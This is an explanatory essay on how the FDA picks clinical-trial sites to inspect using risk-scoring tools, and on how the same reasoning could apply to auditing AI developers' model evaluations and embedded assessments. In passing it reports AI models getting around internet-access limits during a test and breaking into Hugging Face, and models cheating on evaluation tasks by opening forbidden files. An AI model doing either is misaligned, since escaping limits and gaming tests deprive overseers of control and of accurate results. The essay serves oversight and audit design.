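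FDA reviewers also repeated the analysis of deaths without the suspect Chinese data, and the reduction was no longer statistically significant. The original p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so removing almost any group of patients who had done well on apixaban could have had the same effect. The findings on strokes and bleeding were much stronger and didn't depend on those patients. The FDA kept the claim about deaths in the prescribing information. One can disagree with that decision, since even a few doubtful records could change whether a result this close to the threshold is significant.

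### What readers of medical journals learn

Doctors mostly learn about trials from journal articles rather than FDA files. To find out how often those articles mention what inspectors found, Seife collected FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 that described serious findings at trial sites, and tried to match them to published trials. This was difficult because the FDA often blacks out the names of drugs and studies before releasing such documents.

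Seife could identify 57 published trials. The FDA had found evidence of false information in 22 of them (39 percent), protocol violations in 42 (74 percent), poor or inaccurate records in 35 (61 percent) and problems with adverse event reporting in 14 (25 percent). Only three of the 78 journal articles from these trials mentioned the problems. He found no later corrections, retractions or expressions of concern that acknowledged them.

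Seife chose these 57 trials because inspectors had reported serious findings, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how common false data are in trials generally. He could also include only trials he could identify, and these may differ from the rest. The more important figure is that only three of the 78 articles mentioned the problems inspectors found, though there are innocent explanations for part of this. An article published before the inspection couldn't have mentioned it. Authors may also have judged that one bad site among a hundred made no difference, and the arithmetic of large trials suggests they would often have been right.

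That defence doesn't work for a trial like RECORD 4, where the FDA had rejected the entire study. It also requires readers to trust the authors' judgement about whether a problem mattered, when the authors could report the result with and without the affected site. If the inspection came after publication, the paper could still be corrected.

The FDA has since published more about its inspections, but mostly as totals. McGuire and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had previously reported the outcomes they studied. Their article doesn't name the trials, and they say confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing the data, so readers still can't look up whether the FDA doubted a particular study.

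## How well risk scores predict which sites have problems

The FDA knows what its inspectors found at each site they visited, so it can check whether high-scoring sites turn out worse than others, but it has published little of this checking. The main public test of CISST is a study by Hein and colleagues, which compared it with two other kinds of tool and found that the tools often ranked different sites as worst.

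### Three kinds of tool on the same applications

Hein and colleagues ran CISST, SMART and five models that FDA researchers had trained on past inspection results on the site-level datasets from five applications. The applications ranged from 29 sites and about 135 patients to nearly 700 sites and about 15,000 patients. Hein's team didn't know how many sites the FDA had inspected or what it had found, so they couldn't adjust the tools to fit the inspection results.

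SMART and CISST ranked sites in only weakly similar orders. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across the five applications, the average correlation was only about 0.2 in the expected direction. It barely changed when CISST scored each treatment arm separately and kept the worse score. In at least one application the relationship was reversed, and sites with high CISST scores tended to have ordinary SMART scores.

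A correlation of 0.2 is weak. If an application has 300 sites and both sets of scores follow bell curves, about five of the 30 sites that one tool ranks highest would also be in the other tool's top 30, compared with about three if the rankings were unrelated.

The two tools use different information, so some disagreement is reasonable. But if both predicted inspectors' findings well, they would have to agree more than this.

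Hein and colleagues also ran SMART on the individual patients' data from the same trials, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with those from the site-level datasets. Summarizing the data by site evidently removes much of what makes a site look unusual.

The trained models did a little better. The pair that agreed most often gave the same answer, clean or not clean, for about 65 percent of sites, and the pair that agreed least often did so for 58.5 percent. Two models would agree on 54 percent by chance if each marked a random 36 percent of sites as not clean, the share in the 2017 training data.

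Hein and colleagues compared the predictions with the FDA's actual classifications on colour-coded charts. The 2017 models were the most likely to catch sites with a VAI or OAI, but they also seemed to raise more false alarms. SMART raised the fewest false alarms but missed more problem sites, and CISST and the 2016 models fell in between. Hein and colleagues had too few inspection results for statistical tests, so these are impressions from charts, not measured error rates.

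The study has other weaknesses. The FDA had used CISST to choose sites in three of the applications, so the tool helped determine which inspection results were available to test it against. Some sites may also have been in the data used to train the models, which would make those models look better than they are. The models can't handle missing values, such as missing financial disclosures, so Hein and colleagues had to fill them in. They concluded that no single method was the most accurate, that agreement was lower than they had expected, and that the FDA might need a combination of methods.

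### The models trained on past inspections

The trained models come from two unpublished FDA projects, whose results Hein and colleagues report. In 2016, Tang, Rantou and Schuette trained models on 3,561 inspected sites from 2013 to 2015, using 13 risk indicators, most of them from the site-level dataset. They tested each model by five-fold cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the sites, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every site had been in a test. Hein and colleagues picked two of these models, each with an accuracy of about 89 percent and a sensitivity of about 95 percent, meaning that it identified about 95 percent of the OAI sites as OAI.

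About 43 of the sites (1.2 percent) were OAI, so a sensitivity of 95 percent corresponds to finding 41 of them. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 84 to 99 percent. Hein and colleagues also chose the two models because they did well in these tests, which tends to overstate how well they perform.

A model trained on such data can score well by never predicting OAI, the rare class. It would be wrong about whether a site is OAI for only 1.2 percent of sites, but it would be useless. Tang and colleagues used two corrections. One adds artificial OAI sites that resemble the real ones to the training data. The other makes the model more likely to predict OAI. In one of the chosen models, they multiplied the probabilities of NAI and VAI by 0.093 before picking the largest of the three. If the model gives a site an 80 percent chance of NAI, 12 percent of VAI and 8 percent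 of OAI, the first two become 7.4 and 1.1 percent, so the model labels the site OAI even though it gave NAI ten times the probability.

In 2017, Jha, Rantou and Schuette avoided the problem by merging VAI and OAI into one class, which covered 35.8 percent of their 3,035 entries. Their best model, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), misclassified 14 percent of the sites held back for testing. A model that labeled every site clean would have misclassified about 36 percent, so the random forest had some ability to predict which sites pass.

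Both sets of models probably did worse on the five new applications, though, because they disagreed more often than their test error rates can explain. With only two possible answers, two models can disagree about a site only if one of them is wrong. If the 2016 model is wrong about 11 percent of sites and the 2017 model about 14 percent, they can disagree on at most 25 percent, but the best-matched pair disagreed on about 35 percent. At least one of the two must therefore have made more mistakes than in its own tests, assuming that the 89 percent accuracy covers all three classes. One likely reason is that the new files included every site with patients, while the models were trained only on sites the FDA had chosen to inspect.

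### Why most flagged sites would be false alarms

Even with a sensitivity of 95 percent, the share of flagged sites that have serious problems depends on how common such problems are and on the model's specificity, the share of sites without an OAI that it correctly leaves unflagged. Hein and colleagues don't report the specificity, but an accuracy of 89 percent leaves about 386 errors among the 3,561 sites. Even if all of these except the two missed OAI sites were false alarms, the specificity would be 89 percent. The table applies this minimum to 100,000 invented sites, using both the OAI rate from the models' training data and the lower rate that McGuire and colleagues found in later review-based inspections.

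| | OAI rate of 1.2% | OAI rate of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| OAI sites | 1,200 | 300 |
| OAI sites the model flags | 1,140 | 285 |
| Other sites the model flags | 10,868 | 10,967 |
| Share of flagged sites that are OAI | 9.5% (about 1 in 10) | 2.5% (about 1 in 40) |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the columns, because nearly all sites in both are free of serious problems. The number of OAI sites falls by three quarters, so a flagged site is much less likely to be OAI. If the model confused NAI with VAI more often than it raised false OAI alarms, its specificity would be higher, and so would the share of flagged sites that are OAI.

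The flags would still be useful, because a flagged site is about eight times as likely to be OAI as a site picked at random. If the OAI rate is 1.2 percent, four visits to flagged sites would find at least one OAI site in about a third of applications, compared with 5 percent for four random visits. If the OAI rate is 0.3 percent, the figures are about 10 percent and 1 percent. So even with a good model, the FDA should expect most visits to find nothing serious, and a run of clean inspections is weak evidence of whether the model works.

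Lesser problems are easier to predict because they are more common. If the 2017 random forest correctly classified 86 percent of sites with a VAI or OAI and 86 percent of sites without one, then at the rate of these findings in its training data, around 78 percent of the sites it flagged would have one. At the 19 percent rate that McGuire and colleagues found, about 59 percent would. But a reviewer might not want to use an inspection on these sites, since a VAI often has no effect on how the FDA treats the data.

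### What the FDA doesn't learn about unflagged sites

All these calculations assume that a model's error rates are the same at uninspected sites as at inspected ones. There is good reason to doubt this, because the FDA inspects sites that it already suspects or that are large, so its records contain few small sites with ordinary-looking numbers. If some of these sites have invented data, the models have had few examples to learn from. The 95 percent sensitivity is the share of known OAI sites that the model caught, and nobody knows how many OAI sites the FDA would find if it inspected every site.

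The problem can also get worse if the FDA uses a model to pick sites and then trains the next model on what inspectors find there. The new training data will mostly cover the kinds of trouble the old model was built to detect. Inspectors may add to this, because the assignment memo can tell them what looked suspicious, and people who expect a problem may search harder for it.

The FDA could measure what its signals miss by inspecting some randomly chosen unflagged sites. Suppose 100 applications have 30,000 sites in total, the signals flag 3,000 of them, and the FDA uses 80 of its 400 inspections for the random sample.

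| | Sites | Inspections | Sites found with problems | Problem rate | Estimated problem sites in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 320 | 96 | 30% | 900 |
| Unflagged, chosen at random | 27,000 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 2,700 |

A flagged site is three times as likely to have a problem as an unflagged one, but the signals still miss three quarters of the problem sites, because there are so many more unflagged sites. If the FDA had made all 400 visits to flagged sites, it would have found about 120 problem sites instead of 104, but it would have had no way of knowing about the estimated 2,700 among the unflagged sites. That estimate is rough, because it comes from finding problems at eight of 80 unflagged sites, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. Even at 5 percent, more problem sites would be unflagged than flagged.

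Random inspections can only measure problems that are reasonably common, such as VAI results or values that don't match the source records. If 0.3 percent of unflagged sites deserved an OAI, 80 random visits would most likely find none. The FDA would need nearly 1,700 random visits to expect to find five, equal to about four years of its review-based inspections.

The FDA doesn't seem to choose any share of its inspections at random. Wang, Schuette and Kam, in *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA*, write that when the agency uses SMART, "only sites with highest ranks and larger sizes are recommended for inspections". McGuire and colleagues likewise describe a risk-based approach, and neither they nor Hein and colleagues mention random visits. *FDA experiences with a centralized statistical monitoring tool*, a later article about SMART, describes the tool as effective for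 selecting sites that have data anomalies. SMART already ranks sites by their anomalies, so this is a weaker claim than saying it predicts inspection results.

### Studies that visited unflagged sites

Researchers outside the FDA have done something close to the missing experiment. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports on TEMPER, a study of three large cancer trials run by a unit at University College London. The unit's staff chose which sites to visit using triggers such as overdue forms, protocol deviations and slow replies to questions about data. Software matched each chosen site with one that had few triggers but a similar number of patients and time in the trial. Monitors visited both sites in 42 pairs, usually within four weeks of each other.

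The monitors found at least one new major or critical problem at 88 percent of the triggered sites and 81 percent of the sites with few triggers. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. If they had visited only the triggered sites, the triggers would have seemed to predict problems well.

Many of the findings concerned delays in asking patients to renew their consent after an update to the trial's information. Before anyone had seen the results, a review committee that didn't know which visits were triggered had recommended an analysis without these findings. Excluding them made the gap much larger, 86 percent against 60 percent. Critical findings were about twice as common at triggered sites (36 against 19 percent), though this could still be chance. So the triggers probably had some predictive value, but they missed many problems at the sites they didn't flag.

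TEMPER also tested enrollment, one of the attributes in CISST, by making ten extra visits to high-enrolling sites. Stenning and colleagues found no evidence of more problems at these sites after excluding consent findings, which are bound to be more frequent where there are more forms to check. This weakens the assumption that big sites are sloppier. It doesn't show that size is irrelevant to serious misconduct, because these were academic cancer trials and a major finding in TEMPER could be much milder than an OAI.

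Statistical tests did better in a smaller comparison. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) describes 21 site visits in one large international trial. Statistical monitoring had flagged 12 of the sites. The other nine had low scores, but the trial's own country teams thought they might have problems. The monitor found something wrong at 11 of the 12 flagged sites but at only two of the other nine, which suggests that the statistics identified problem sites better than local staff did. Most of the findings were minor, and only one flagged site had a serious one.

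Such comparisons are rare. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports of methods for spotting troubled sites. Of the 21 that tested their method, nine had no information on whether the flagged sites really had problems, and only TEMPER was a controlled study designed in advance. The review concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider use.

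### Tests on known fraud and failed inspections

*Central site monitoring* (Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues, 2014) tested statistical checks on four applications that the FDA had already inspected. The FDA had judged the data unreliable in two and reliable in two. Statisticians at a research company, who knew only that two of the four had unreliable data, looked for unusual patterns such as too little variation in measurements, unbalanced assignment to treatments and too few adverse events. They identified the right two applications, which guessing would have done one time in six. They also gave their highest level of concern to five of the six sites where inspectors had found serious problems.

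In the data from one of these sites, patients 10 to 18 all got treatment B, even though the trial was supposed to put two patients on treatment A for each one on B. If each assignment was independent, the chance of nine B's in a row is about 1 in 20,000. Inspectors had found that the site didn't follow the procedures for keeping treatments secret.

The result is less general than it looks, because all five sites that the statisticians correctly flagged as having serious problems were in the same application. In the other bad application, inspectors had found serious problems with one site's drug records. The statisticians rated that site as no concern because they had no data on drug records. They were right that the application was bad, but for a different reason from the FDA's. Their lower levels of concern were not very useful, since they had at least some concern about five of the six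 sites that inspectors found clean.

The four applications had 413 sites, and the FDA had inspected 21. Lindblad and colleagues give the number of high-concern sites as 25 in one part of their paper and 17 in another, but by either count the FDA had inspected only six of them. Nobody knows whether the uninspected high-concern sites had problems or were false alarms.

Checking the balance of treatment assignments and the variation in measurements revealed the most serious problems in this study. The site-level dataset doesn't show the order of assignments or the spread of results, which may be one reason SMART gave such different rankings when Hein and colleagues ran it on patients' data.

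The best-documented test on real fraud used data from ESPS2, a stroke prevention trial with 7,040 patients at 60 sites. One site had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom never received the trial drugs. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) describes a reanalysis that ran 838 tests for each site. The analysts were not told which site was fraudulent or what had happened there. The software flagged five sites and ranked the fraudulent one second. Its patients had reported no minor side effects, and their laboratory results and pulse rates were suspiciously alike.

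The top-ranked site had an innocent explanation, since its patients were older and sicker than those at the other sites. An inspector following the ranking could still have reached the fraudulent site on the second visit. De Viron and colleagues also repeated the analysis with less and less data and found that the software could have flagged the fraudulent site by May 1991, about a year before the trial's team began a detailed check of its data. This early warning would help a sponsor more than the FDA.

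De Viron and colleagues work for CluePoints, which sells the software. They also used data that the sponsor had already cleaned, which may have made the fraud easier to see. A more basic limit is that researchers can only test these methods on frauds that somebody has discovered. ESPS2's leaders became suspicious because of inconsistencies in the site's forms. A more carefully hidden fraud might never be discovered, so researchers couldn't use it as a test case.

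Researchers can avoid this problem by planting invented data in a genuine trial, and the results so far are mixed. In an experiment by O'Kelly that Cragg and colleagues summarise, doctors made up data for three sites. The method caught one of them and wrongly flagged one of the 19 others. Knepper and colleagues found six of seven planted sites in their best scenario. But because sites with invented data were rare, even the scenario with the highest share of correct flags had only three such sites among the 11 flagged.

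Widespread faults are also hard for these tools to find, even if some sites are sound. De Viron and colleagues say the software may miss problems that affect more than a fifth of the data. Wang and colleagues say SMART works best with at least ten sites.

### The case for choosing sites by risk

Choosing sites by risk also steers visits towards the large ones that can sway a trial's result. The median site in Hein and colleagues' five applications had 13 patients. In the largest application, four randomly chosen sites would have, on average, about 86 of the 15,000 patients, or 0.6 percent. Even if all four were fraudulent, the trial's conclusion would probably stand. High enrollment can therefore be a good reason to visit a site even if TEMPER is right that enrollment doesn't predict problems.

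In ESPS2, visits to the four sites that SMART ranked highest would have included the fraudulent one, while four random visits among the 60 sites would have had a 1 in 15 chance of including it. An agency that makes three to five visits per application would be foolish to give up that advantage.

The FDA could keep most of the advantage of targeting its inspections and still learn about the sites it passes over. For example, it could choose the sites for one visit in four by lottery, with each site's chance proportional to its number of patients. The fraudulent site in ESPS2 would have had a 6 percent chance of being drawn, compared with 1.7 percent if every site had the same chance. Because the FDA would know each site's chance, it could weight the findings accordingly and estimate what share of a trial's patients were at sites with problems.

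## What an auditor of AI evaluations would choose from

OSI picks sites to inspect from a list that the sponsor has to file. AI developers file no such list of the tests they run on their own models, so an auditor would first have to find out which tests were run. Most parts of a drug application have a rough counterpart in AI testing, but none has an exact one.

### Release decisions and safety thresholds

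The counterpart of a marketing application is a developer's decision to release a model, along with the results it publishes to support that decision. But the developer makes the decision, and in the United States no agency has to approve a model first.

Release can also be too late for an audit. A drug awaiting approval reaches few people outside its trials, whereas developers use unreleased models in their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That incident is one reason *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, focuses on developers' internal use of AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has also stopped tying some of its work to releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies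 instead of single models, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically.

A pivotal trial corresponds to the evaluation that decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Many developers have published frameworks that describe such thresholds and the safeguards they would then add, but readers often can't tell which test decides whether a threshold has been crossed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, so the scores may be out of date.

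Even when a threshold is clear, a developer may use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has crossed it. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risks of automated research from internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how its staff used the model. An auditor would have to ask the developer, preferably before the results came in, which of these would change its decision.

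A drug sponsor has to show that its drug works, but an AI developer that wants to stay below a safety threshold has to show that its model lacks a certain capability. Testing too low a dose will probably make the sponsor's trial fail, whereas giving the model too little time or poor tools makes the developer more likely to pass. When developers publish scores to attract customers, they want strong results, as sponsors do. An auditor would therefore need to know what claim each result supports.

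### What counts as a site

A trial site could correspond to a task family, a test run or an outside contractor. A task family is a group of similar tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, and contributes part of the overall score, as a site contributes part of a trial's result. But sites in a trial treat similar patients in the same way, while task families differ on purpose, so an odd result in one family may only mean that its tasks are harder. If one team runs all the families with the same harness, a fault in the harness will affect all of them.

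A test run is one launch of an evaluation, with a particular version of the model and particular settings. Like a trial site, it has its own date and records, but it is much easier to leave off a list. A sponsor has to list even the sites that enrolled nobody, while a developer can start a run, dislike the settings and start again without telling anyone.

Contractors are the organisations most like trial sites, because they have their own staff and records. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of abilities such as offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. Every site in a trial has to follow the same protocol, but these teams use their own methods, so two contractors could get different results without either having made a mistake.

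The most practical unit to audit is probably one team's tests of one task family on one version of the model. That keeps the units small enough to check and shows who was responsible for each.

### Transcripts, logs and changes of plan

The source records of an AI evaluation are transcripts and logs. A transcript contains what the model received and what it produced, including the commands it ran. In one respect it is better than a patient's chart, because software writes it during the test and nobody has to fill it in from memory. But in a clinical trial, the clinic keeps the charts and the sponsor keeps the database, so an FDA inspector can compare the records of two separate parties. An AI developer that runs its own tests holds both the transcripts and the summary. If it altered or deleted a transcript, no other party would have the original.

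An auditor might get around this by adapting the FDA's check on drug supplies, in which inspectors compare the vials a site used with the infusions it reported. Test attempts use computing time, and the systems that allocate it usually keep records of their own. If those records show enough computing time for 600 attempts and the developer reports 425, the auditor should ask about the other 175.

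An evaluation can also produce thousands of transcripts. Suppose it has eight task families of 40 tasks each, and the model attempts every task ten times. That makes 3,200 transcripts. If each has 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), or roughly 37,500 words, one person would need about 8,000 hours to read all 120 million words. Software can search all the transcripts, which an FDA inspector can't do with paper charts, but it makes mistakes. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

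Protocol deviations correspond to discarded runs, excluded tasks and changes to the harness. The match is loose because a deviation requires a protocol, and a developer may not have written down in advance how many attempts it would make or which tasks it would count. Engineers often change harnesses, mostly to fix bugs. Without a plan written before the test, an auditor can't easily tell a bug fix from a change made because someone disliked the score.

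When a test can be repeated, an auditor can rerun it instead of reading the old records, an option the FDA lacks. For an unreleased or retired model, this is possible only if the developer still has the version it tested and lets the auditor use it.

### A draft filing

The table below sketches a hypothetical AI counterpart of the site-level dataset. Its entries come from an invented test of hacking ability in which the developer treats a score of 50 percent as crossing its threshold. Each row of a real file would cover one task family, one version of the model and one testing team. The table shows one such row, with its fields listed from top to bottom.

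| Field | What the developer enters | Closest FDA field | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL | Version tested, and whether its safeguards were on | ARM | Internal version, safeguards off |
| FAMILY | Task family, and the threshold it bears on | SITEID, ENDPOINT | Network intrusion; 50% |
| TESTER | The developer's staff or a named contractor | LASTNAME | Staff |
| HARNESS | Version, and changes after testing began | IMPDEV | Version 3; one change |
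| TASKS | Tasks planned and excluded | SCREEN, EFFPOP | 40 planned, 6 excluded |
| ATTEMPTS | Attempts per task, and attempts discarded | DISCSTUD | 10 per task; 25 discarded and repeated |
| SCORE | Successes among the attempts counted | TRTEFFR2 | 143 of 340 (42%) |
| SPREAD | How results varied between tasks and between repeats | TRTEFFS, since dropped | 12 tasks always solved, 17 never, 5 sometimes |
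| ELICIT | Staff time spent on elicitation, and setups tried | None | 3 weeks of one person's time; 4 setups |
| LIMITS | Token and time limits, and attempts that hit one | None | 1 million tokens or 2 hours; 102 attempts |
| OVERRIDES | Scores that staff changed by hand, and in which direction | None | 5, all from success to failure |
| CHEATING | Attempts with suspected cheating, and their scores | None | 17, all scored as failures |
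| RECORDS | Where the transcripts are, and how many are missing | None (in the separate list of contractors) | All 425 kept |

The 42 percent score is well below the threshold, but several entries could raise it. The developer excluded six tasks. If the model had solved all six on every attempt, its score would be 203 of 400, or 51 percent. In 102 attempts, the model ran out of tokens or time. If a third of those would have succeeded with higher limits, the score would be 177 of 340, or 52 percent. Counting the 17 attempts with suspected cheating as successes would bring it to 47 percent.

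All of these decisions may have been right. A bug could have made the excluded tasks impossible, and a model that found the answers in a file it wasn't supposed to open hasn't shown that it can break into a network. But an auditor with this row would know to start with the 60 transcripts from the excluded tasks, just as an inspector at site 017 would start with the charts of the three placebo patients whom the sponsor left out.

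The SPREAD field also helps in judging how precise the score is. The model solved most tasks either every time or never, so repeating them added little information about how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Calculated from the 34 tasks, the standard error is about 8 points, which puts the score of 42 percent only one standard error below the threshold of 50. If all 340 attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.42 × 0.58/340), or 2.7 percentage points, and the score would be about three standard errors below the threshold.

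Software could fill in much of this file from the logs, including the attempts, limits and scores. Someone would have to judge what to enter for ELICIT and CHEATING, much as a sponsor has to decide which protocol deviations are important. Three weeks of elicitation by an expert may achieve more than three months by a beginner. A developer could also leave out a whole run, and an auditor could not tell from any single row, so the filing would need a separate list of every run, including abandoned ones.

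### What developers publish now

Developers usually report test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, and some publish separate risk reports. These documents contain some of what the draft filing asks for, but often omit the information an auditor would use to choose what to inspect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. The draft filing asks for these details mainly in the fields from HARNESS to CHEATING.

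Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, relies substantially on evidence that Anthropic summarises but hasn't published, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Ordinary readers can learn what Anthropic concluded from its internal test suites but can't see the attempts behind the conclusion.

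Companies also control what outside reviewers can reveal. For its own *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to the participating developers' most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). It also had non-public information about the models and how the companies used and monitored them. The developers then approved which non-public details METR could publish. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR worked from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. These sources are closer to a sponsor's account of its trial than to patients' charts.

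### Auditors inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested a model over an internet connection before its release, without seeing the developer's systems. Their own results can show that a reported score is wrong, but not why. Since March 2026 a few have worked inside the companies, in what Charnock and colleagues call embedded assessments. They get access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work.

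METR carried out the first one at Anthropic. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and METR reports several new vulnerabilities. This showed that an outsider could work inside a developer and find things its staff had missed, but METR was testing safeguards and didn't check whether Anthropic had reported its evaluations correctly.

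METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An FDA inspector limited to seven agreed questions, without access to the main set of records, would not learn much about a site.

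Charnock and colleagues propose much broader terms. Evaluators would get any information they requested unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and keep control of their conclusions. The paper also discusses unannounced assessments at the evaluator's discretion. Its recommendations concern how developers monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally. Checking published scores is a different task, but the same access would make it possible.

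Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes. It can only ask for cuts in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR can publicly dispute them. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish. Of the current arrangements, METR's with Anthropic seems to give an auditor the most freedom to choose what to examine.

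OpenAI announced four narrower pilots a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The one closest to an FDA inspection is by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December 2026, on OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's staff can read selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts from past runs, and OpenAI decides whether they can see anything more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It isn't taking payment, and it says its access isn't "employee-like".

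METR has more freedom in its OpenAI pilot, though only within one large training run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the AI writer Mowshowitz, quotes the terms, under which METR will set its own priorities and can sample versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and the logs of OpenAI's monitoring. METR is like an inspector who can read any chart at one site but has no say in which site that is.

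Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has agreed to examine four questions in four months with a team of six. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and it can talk only to employees OpenAI authorises. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The remaining partner, Goodfire, will analyse the insides of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

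Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. The logs matter more than the messages for checking a reported score, but staff often mention a discarded run or a late change of harness to colleagues, and an auditor who saw those messages would know which logs to ask for.

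### How much access an auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and suggest it as a baseline. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

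Reading transcripts would help most against careless reporting, because an auditor at the levels now possible could find excluded tasks or a wrong total but couldn't be sure that the developer had handed over genuine and complete records. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors records of how a company allocates its computing power, which would help them detect missing runs. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's chosen approach. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, though that doesn't make the classification wrong.

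Goyal and colleagues ask whether an auditor who can't get one resource can compensate with more of another. They vary the number of queries, computing power, and access to the model's internals. For each combination, they train a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job, and measure how well it does. Combinations that give equally good audits lie on the same curve, which shows how much of one resource can replace another.

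They tried this on three tasks. In the first, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and more computing power helped more than access to the internals. In the second, with 1,500 small classifiers, the probe had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Here access mattered most. In the third, the probe looked for lies by four large language models. Some access to the internals was crucial, but further access didn't always help when the lies were of a new kind.

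A test score is an average over many answers, like the difference between groups, so an auditor who wants to check only the score may do well with many queries and ample computing power. The auditor would need to see more to find out whether the developer swapped or invented answers. This is only an analogy, because the first two experiments used tiny models and artificial data. The study also doesn't vary access to logs and documents, although Goyal and colleagues say their method could include them.

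### What laws and the White House accord offer

All the embedded assessments so far depend on the developer's consent. So does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, internal teams that check them, third-party auditors, and a committee of independent directors. The auditors are to assess whether the controls work, which isn't the same as checking reported results.

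On 3 December 2026 the White House set dates for carrying out the AI accord. The companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Since the companies hire the auditor, it can choose what to check only if its contract allows it.

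Illinois will make audits compulsory for large AI developers under SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. The threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Charnock and colleagues quote the main clause, which requires these developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer chooses the auditor, who checks whether it has met its duties under the law, such as publishing a safety framework. The clause doesn't mention test records. An auditor could reasonably ask for them if the framework promises particular tests, but would have little to check if the framework is vague.

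Congress could still limit such laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed a version that would let stronger state laws stand.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring records. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation that includes a detailed description of their evaluations and the results. They can show that they comply with the Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to arrange for qualified independent evaluators to run their own tests of the models.

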